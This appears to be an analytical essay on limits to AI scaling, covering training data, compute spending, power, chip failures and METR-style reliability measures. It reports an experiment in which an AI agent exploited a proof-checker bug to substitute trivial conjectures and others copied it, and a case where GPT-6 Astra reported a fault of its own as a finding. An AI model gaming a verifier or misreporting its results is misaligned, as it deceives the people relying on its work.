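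If the 5.17-fold saving held for the largest models, it would postpone the shortage by about two years at the faster growth rate. That is far from certain, because DeepSeek's training set is about 165,000 times larger than the one used to measure the saving. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also gives some reason for caution. It converts every reused token into an equivalent amount of fresh text, and finds that extra compute brings diminishing returns as models grow and data becomes more abundant. Its largest model had 600 million parameters.

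### Text written by models

Language models can produce unlimited text, but training on it carelessly makes later models worse. Suppose one sentence in a million states some obscure fact, and a model generates a million sentences to train its successor. The fact has a 37 percent chance of appearing in none of them. In that case the successor never learns it, and neither does any model trained only on the successor's output. Rare material disappears first, and each generation adds random errors.

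The harm from training models on generated data depends on whether developers keep the original text. In a simple case, each model estimates an average from a new batch of data generated by the previous model, and each batch adds a random error with variance v.

- If every generation discards the older data, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the variance is 100v.
- If every generation keeps all the earlier data, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the total. It therefore adds only v/k² to the variance, and the sum v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds 1.65v.

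The same condition seems to matter for language models, although they are far more complicated than an average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might speed up or slow down very advanced AI, cites evidence that naive repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau or decline. It also cites several methods that avoid this by curating the output or mixing it with other data.

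Keeping the old text only prevents decline. For the next model to improve, the new text has to be better than what the current model would ordinarily write. A developer can get such text by keeping only the proofs or programs that pass a check, as in the search for discoveries that Avestimehr and colleagues analyse. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go similarly, by searching ahead from its current judgment of a position and then training on what the search found. Simulators can also supply training data, and faster computers let them produce more of it. Because of these options, Genewein and colleagues think the data shortage may slow progress without blocking it.

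The supply of usable training data depends on the ability to correct errors in it. Where an accurate verifier exists and is easy to run, developers can use compute to generate almost unlimited data in place of human text. In history or law, where checking takes an expert, errors in the generated text would contaminate the training set. If error correction lags, training data could therefore run short, but only in subjects that are hard to check.

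### Chips and spending

Compute is a different kind of limit because money can buy more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year and that the chip performance a dollar buys rises 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2, which matches the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from spending and a quarter from better chips.

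The supply of chips grows more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. This also splits neatly into two factors, since the largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is 2.5. A training run that grows fivefold while the supply grows 2.5-fold doubles its share of the supply every year. The time until it reaches some maximum share is therefore

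years = log₂(maximum share / starting share)

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025 (an H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second). At 40 percent of their top speed, they would do about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, so Grok 4 used about 0.25 percent of a year's supply. The table's starting shares are higher to allow for larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

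| Starting share of a year's supply | Years until the run takes 20% | Years until it takes 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 4.3 |

A single training run would therefore not use up the world's chips until the 2030s, unless secret runs are already very large. But a developer also needs chips for experiments and for its customers, so a company's total demand should reach the limit sooner.

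Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent. Even with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest included compute for recommendation systems, smaller developers and other companies' cloud services.

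OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If the top two developers start with 20 percent of that stock and keep growing a third faster than it does, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the whole industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold a year to keep up fourfold growth. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", for example if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

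For now, AI companies are still finding the money to scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, three times its spending in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, while its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to around $45 billion by May. But there are signs of strain. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so renters got less for each dollar even as new chips became better value. Capital spending also takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

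Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop in 2029 even if spending stops growing. Companies would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could still find better uses for them. Growth would slow, though, so premise 4 is right if "limit" means slower growth.

### How long a training run can last

Developers have also used more compute by training for longer. Training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that extending it further will soon stop being worthwhile. Starting a run commits a developer to the chips and methods available at the time, whereas waiting a few months gives access to better ones but leaves less time to train before the planned release date.

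The best length for a training run that must end on a fixed date depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. Suppose useful compute per month of training grows at a continuous rate g with the run's start date. A run of length d starts d before the end date, so its total useful compute is proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. That makes g equal to ln(4.05), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length 1/1.4 years, or about 8.6 months.

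The 90 percent interval runs from 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, training time will reach the limit in about May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the best run, which brings this limit closer, but it also makes the limit less important because better algorithms achieve more with the same compute.

Once training runs stop getting longer, compute that has been growing fivefold will grow only about 3.6-fold (5/1.4), unless developers add chips faster. Adding chips requires either more power at one site or a way to train across several sites.

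### Power and large sites

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

These sites could just about keep pace with the growth of training runs until early 2028, provided their owners devoted whole sites to a single run and construction finished on time. Running for 8.6 months at 40 percent of its top speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, 27 times as many as Grok 4 took. If runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, they will reach that size in August 2027. Hyperion could complete a run of 3.3 × 10²⁸ operations, a size the trend reaches in February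 2028, a month after the site is due. After that, developers would need still larger sites or runs spread over several sites.

Whole companies are adding power quickly as well. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

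In a 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI projected that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by the end of the decade, with power the tightest of the four constraints it considered. A run that size would need about 22 million H100-equivalents for 8.6 months, more than the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach that size in early 2029, ahead of the projection. Epoch AI's current dashboard still shows the trends in compute, cost and site size continuing through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with its warning in May about the next few years. Both could be right if the largest runs keep growing by taking a bigger share of each company's chips while growth in the companies' total compute slows.

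Political opposition to data centres may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. The projections are based on how fast companies can build, so they may be too optimistic if local opposition spreads.

### Chips that fail during training

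In a large training run all the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole run. If each chip fails once every m hours on average, independently of the others, a cluster of n chips has a failure every m/n hours on average. A cluster with ten times as many chips is therefore interrupted ten times as often.

In 2024, Meta reported that a cluster of 16,384 GPUs training its Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The overall rate works out to about one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and a cluster of a million about every three minutes.

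The standard defence is checkpointing. The system regularly saves the model's parameters and the rest of its training state, and after a failure it replaces the broken machine and resumes from the last save. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each failure. If a save takes s minutes and happens every t minutes, saving uses a fraction s/t of the time. Failures come every M minutes and destroy half an interval of work on average, so they waste a further t/(2M). The total fraction wasted is smallest when t = √(2sM), where it equals √(2s/M). If restarting takes r minutes, that adds r/M.

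The table applies this to Llama 3's failure rate. The formula is only approximate when losses are large.

| GPUs | Time between interruptions | Time lost with 10-second saves and 2-minute restarts | Time lost with 1-second saves and 12-second restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 17% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | Nearly all | 17% |

A million GPUs with the faster system lose the same share of time as 100,000 with the slower one. To keep that share from rising as a cluster grows, saving and restarting have to speed up in proportion to the number of chips, or the chips have to become more reliable. Premise 3 applies almost literally here, because without better correction a cluster can become so large that it gets nothing done.

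Engineers have kept up so far. Meta's Llama 3 cluster spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre, and its 2025 technical report describes hardware interruptions several times an hour. When part of the system failed, the rest paused for tens of seconds, instead of ten minutes or more, and then continued at about 97 percent of normal speed. The chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time, though about 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats. That is close to Meta's figure despite much more frequent failures, but the comparison is loose because the two companies used different chips and definitions.

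Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash because the chip returns a wrong number without any error signal, and the mistake can spread into every parameter of the model. Meta attributed only six of the 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, but that count excludes undetected cases, which wouldn't have caused an interruption. Google's system immediately repeats any training step whose results look suspicious and compares the chips' intermediate results to find the faulty one. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a hardware fault, or about one step in 6,700.

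Repeating a step works so well because the computation has an exact right answer, which a working chip will reproduce. McCourt and colleagues' approach, in which the model learns to tolerate faults, would become attractive only if chips failed far more often. Neither approach helps when a model produces a false statement without any computing error.

### A forecast from 2021

People have predicted before that the cost of scaling would soon become unbearable. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) collected data from over 1,000 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. Statistical theory implies that making a model k times better takes at least k⁴ times as much computation. In practice it took about k⁹ times as much, so halving the error rate required more than 500 times the computation. One image-recognition system from 2018 had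 half the error rate of AlexNet, from 2012, and used over 1,000 times as much computation. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase, and the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer.

They then extended the curve. Recent gains suggested that the error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, would fall to 5 percent by 2025. Reaching that rate would take 10²⁸ operations, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They didn't expect anyone to do this. They thought researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on such problems and let progress languish.

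Five years later, a training run of 10²⁸ operations no longer looks absurd. Colossus 2 could complete one in a little over six months at 40 percent of its top speed. At $3 an hour for each H100, the run would cost about $21 billion, less than half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. No known training run has been that large, but if training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in mid-2027.

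Thompson and colleagues were right that costs would climb steeply and that researchers would look for more efficient methods, but they underestimated how much companies would pay. A main reason is that the money now buys a system that can do many tasks, rather than a slightly better image classifier. They judged the idea of training such a system "far from being realized", because performance fell sharply when the test images differed even slightly from the training images. Large language models have since made the idea work well enough to sell, and one expensive training run can now earn money from coding, writing and research. Anyone who extrapolates today's costs has the same difficulty, because the next model's value and price are equally uncertain.

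### Two assessments from 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its November 2026 report comes fairly close to the resource version of premise 4. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that it now faces constraints on data and compute, which shift the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models, and quotes its verdict on the investment so far: "AI is not yet paying its way." The headline's phrase "running out of road" is the outlet's own.

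The verdict on investment is consistent with Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, because even $45 billion a year is small next to capital spending of nearly $1 trillion. The move to reasoning mainly relieves the shortage of text. It doesn't relieve the shortage of chips and power, since long chains of reasoning run on the same hardware. The panel is also cautious about its own foresight and expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the report, says that insiders in the field in 2021 underestimated how far scaling would go.

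Genewein and colleagues are less inclined to see a limit. They multiply three annual growth rates: hardware performance per dollar (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold). The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", or compute adjusted for better algorithms. Investment is the factor most likely to slow. If it stopped growing, the other two would still give 4.5-fold growth a year.

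Genewein and colleagues conclude that if the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today will take about $250,000 in six years. Frontier training could therefore slow while repeated attempts and checks on existing models become much cheaper. A developer who can't afford a larger model might still be able to afford more error correction. But they also warn that memory and the connections between chips may not keep up with arithmetic, so that chips spend more time waiting for data. They don't rule out that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

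The bottleneck on their list closest to premise 3 is what they call the evaluation problem, which isn't a shortage of a physical resource. As systems become more capable, developers need tests and feedback that improve just as fast, and without them training may stall or reward the wrong behaviour. They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some agents told the rest that this was cheating and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop it. More compute would have produced more false proofs, because the fault was in the proof checker.

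## How reliability has changed in frontier systems

The length of the tasks that AI systems complete at a given success rate has grown roughly tenfold a year since 2024, according to the time horizons that the nonprofit METR publishes. It would have stopped growing if unreliability were holding the systems back. But software can grade most of METR's tasks, and the same models do much worse on the jobs that employees at AI companies give them.

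### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Take the average of their successful times as the length of each task.
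2. Run the AI agent six times on each task and let software grade the results.
3. Look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work, and have people rescore them.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent on short tasks to near zero on long ones.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the result is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent.

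The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who knows the code might need much less time.

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the measurements, and the last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

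| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

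Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within two months she thought her prediction was much too low.

The intervals widen because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar criticism of the original suite, which had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range where 2025's progress took place. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

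The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this possible bias remains untested.

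### The update of November 2026

Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but among models released since 2024, they doubled every 89 days on the January suite. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that suite, put the new pace at about tenfold a year and guessed that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute.

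Progress has not yet slowed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, published on 20 November, from a new suite that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

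Models did worse on METR's tasks that required judgment. One task was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". There are too few judgment tasks to fit a trend.

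We would expect this pattern from reinforcement learning, since software can score a program or a proof but not the choice of a research question. For premise 4, this means the strongest evidence against a limit on reliability comes from the work that is easiest to check.

### Why there is no 99 percent horizon

A system that succeeds 50 or even 80 percent of the time is not reliable by most standards. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

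To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than 1 percent of the time, METR would need about 300 independent runs on tasks of similar length without a failure. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, because if even 2 percent are impossible as written, a perfect agent can't reach 99 percent. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

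METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. Estimating how far behind the 99 percent horizon would be requires a theory of how agents fail.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord proposed the simplest such theory in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of surviving to the end then halves with every additional stretch of length h:

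P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

For any required success rate p, the longest suitable task is h × log₂(1/p). The factor log₂(1/p) is 0.32 at 80 percent and 0.0145 at 99 percent. The table applies this formula to a 40-hour horizon, roughly GPT-6 Astra's. The last column shows how long it would take for a 40-hour task to reach each success rate if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Required success rate | Multiple of the 50% horizon | Longest suitable task | Wait for a 40-hour task |
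|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours | None |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes | 34 months |

On this account, models reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about six doublings after they reach 50 percent. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes another 3.3 doublings, or about a year. A model that completes a week's work half the time is therefore 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. But the lag is a fixed number of doublings, so reliability isn't falling further behind.

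Ord's formula roughly matched METR's early data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in March 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon first estimated at 59 minutes. From that figure, the formula gives a success rate of 95 percent on a four-minute task and 6 percent on a four-hour one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on tasks over about four hours.

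The predicted ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon, 0.32, fits less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.18. For o3, the figures are 92 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were further from the prediction, at 289 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

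Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A model with results like these can complete four out of five tasks only when the tasks are much shorter.

This makes Ord's six doublings look optimistic. If METR's logistic curve still held far out in its tail, GPT-5's ratio would put its 99 percent horizon at about 1/280 of its 50 percent horizon. That is eight doublings, or 29 months at the current pace. However, METR has too little data in that range to trust the curve.

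How failures are spread across tasks also matters for error correction. If a model had an independent 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task, three attempts with a perfect verifier would raise success to 88 percent, and ten attempts to 99.9 percent. But GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks and is inconsistent on another third. If each attempt at an inconsistent task has a 50 percent chance of success, three attempts would raise overall success to 63 percent. More attempts could not raise it above 67 percent, because the model always fails the remaining tasks.

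People disagree about whether the lag is constant. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed in early 2026 that the 80 percent horizon had returned to its older, slower trend after o3 while the 50 percent horizon kept accelerating. If that continues, dependable work will fall further behind occasional success, which would support premise 2 fairly directly. Another commenter replied that measurement noise may have inflated recent 50 percent estimates, and some METR staff share this view. In that case, recent progress at 50 percent was slower than it looked, and the gap is smaller than it appears.

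### Models at real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

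A score of 65 percent is a failure here because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models also tended to miss the harder requirements. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

One of the mistakes illustrates a lack of error correction. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Although its results contained evidence of the fault, GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

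In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in November. However, Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

AI agents still fail most paid freelance projects, but here too they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and count it only if it is at least as good. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began. Eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent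 for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1 percent. At that pace the pass rate doubles about every three months, close to METR's rate.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

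OpenAI measured its agents in more detail in a follow-up published on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. According to Faisal, OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

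Google published similar data in Gemini 4 Argon's model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. The publication Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses figures from Google and OpenAI to attack the best-known forecasts. He compares the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. Faisal puts the real-world figures at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly six to nine hours. Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead because tests that software can grade leave out most of the mess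 of real work, even in programming. He also finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June, because the task length measured inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

Naam discusses three objections himself. The first is that his benchmark figures are time horizons converted from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. An error in the conversion would change the gap.

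Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. METR reported in early November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the public version of its study was heavily redacted. Naam blames Anthropic for the redactions and calls them irresponsible. Without the underlying data, outsiders can't use Anthropic's experience as evidence for either side.

Employees sometimes give an agent a job it can't complete, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. The objection about these impossible tasks matters because they lower the success rate at every task length, and they shorten the 80 percent horizon much more than the 50 percent one.

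In OpenAI's figures, agents complete 46 percent of tasks that take about three hours. If they fail at a constant rate, as in Ord's model, their 80 percent horizon should be about 50 minutes. If instead 15 percent of tasks fail whatever their length and only the rest follow Ord's model, the same 46 percent at three hours gives an 80 percent horizon of about 18 minutes, close to Naam's 16. A modest share of failures unrelated to length could therefore account for a large part of the difference between 50 minutes and 16. This doesn't prove that 15 percent of OpenAI's tasks would fail regardless of length, and the two figures may cover different sets of tasks.

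If this explanation is right, a company could raise its 80 percent horizon without a better model by giving agents better instructions and access. But until it did, no increase in the length of task a model can handle would bring overall success above 85 percent, so six doublings of that length would not achieve 99 percent.

The two kinds of human time also differ. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's and Google's tasks come from people who know their projects well. If a newcomer needs five times as long as an employee for the same job, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about sevenfold. Messiness probably explains some of the remaining gap. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

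None of these points refutes Naam's claim about growth, because a constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference in human experience, would leave the growth rate unchanged. One possible explanation is that employees hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, and a three-hour task from October may be more demanding than one from June. The comparison gives reason to doubt that METR's doubling time applies to ordinary work, but it covers only a few months at one company, which is too little to establish a different doubling time.

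### Consistency and robustness

A success rate also leaves out much of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group at Princeton, address this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with a reworded instruction, a changed environment or a tool that fails.
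- **Predictability:** whether its confidence matches its chance of being right.
- **Safety:** whether it respects its limits, and how much harm its failures do.

Measuring these separately matters because accuracy can rise without them improving. An agent that solves half its tasks might solve the same half every time, so its user can learn which tasks to give it. Or it might solve each task on half its attempts, so its user has to check everything. Both agents would have the same accuracy, and by METR's method they could have the same time horizon.

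Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two standard sets of agent tasks and found that recent models' gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. For finished agents, this is the clearest evidence for premise 2. The study dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover later models, and benchmark tasks may not represent the variations an agent encounters in use.

Predictability could do the most to reduce the work of correcting errors. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 100 pieces of work and flags the 20 pieces it is least sure of, which contain 9 of the errors. A person who checks only the flagged work leaves 1 error among the other 80 pieces. The agent is no more accurate, but nearly 99 percent of its unchecked work is right.

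### Mathematics, where checking is cheapest

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows that an agent's success rate can matter little when a good verifier exists. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that an unreleased model worked on about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly from a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9 percent. That rate would be unacceptable in accounting or surgery, but here it produced hundreds of advances in mathematics.

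A failed proof, by contrast, can be discarded. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45 percent of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with code for the proof checker Lean. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

Even in mathematics, the checking was incomplete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. That is only 0.4 percent of the total, but Lean catches this sort of mistake automatically. Mathematicians have to check the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, and their time is much scarcer than compute.

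Ord's formula can be used to estimate how much a verifier helps. If a system can generate attempts until one passes a perfect check, a 10 percent success rate is enough, at an average of ten attempts. An agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches that rate on tasks of about 133 hours. If nobody checks the work and 99 percent reliability is required, the same agent is limited to tasks of about 35 minutes. A verifier that is easy to run therefore lets the same model handle tasks about 230 times longer. The true factor is probably smaller, since repeated attempts often fail in the same way.

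Most work lies between these cases because a person can check it, at a price. Suppose a task takes an hour to do by hand, checking the agent's version takes c hours, and the person redoes the task if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p)

and the agent saves time only if p is greater than c. At the 46 percent that OpenAI measured on two-to-four-hour research tasks, checking has to take less than 46 percent as long as doing the work. That is plausible for a program with good tests. It is much less so for a research plan, where a reviewer may have to redo most of the thinking to find the flaw, and may still miss it.

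The same rule helps explain why basic charts were the first of Epoch's tasks to be automated. A researcher can see almost immediately whether such a chart is right, so automation is worthwhile even if the model sometimes gets it wrong. But to catch the mistake in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, someone had to ask why a fifth of the answers were missing and then look up the token limit.
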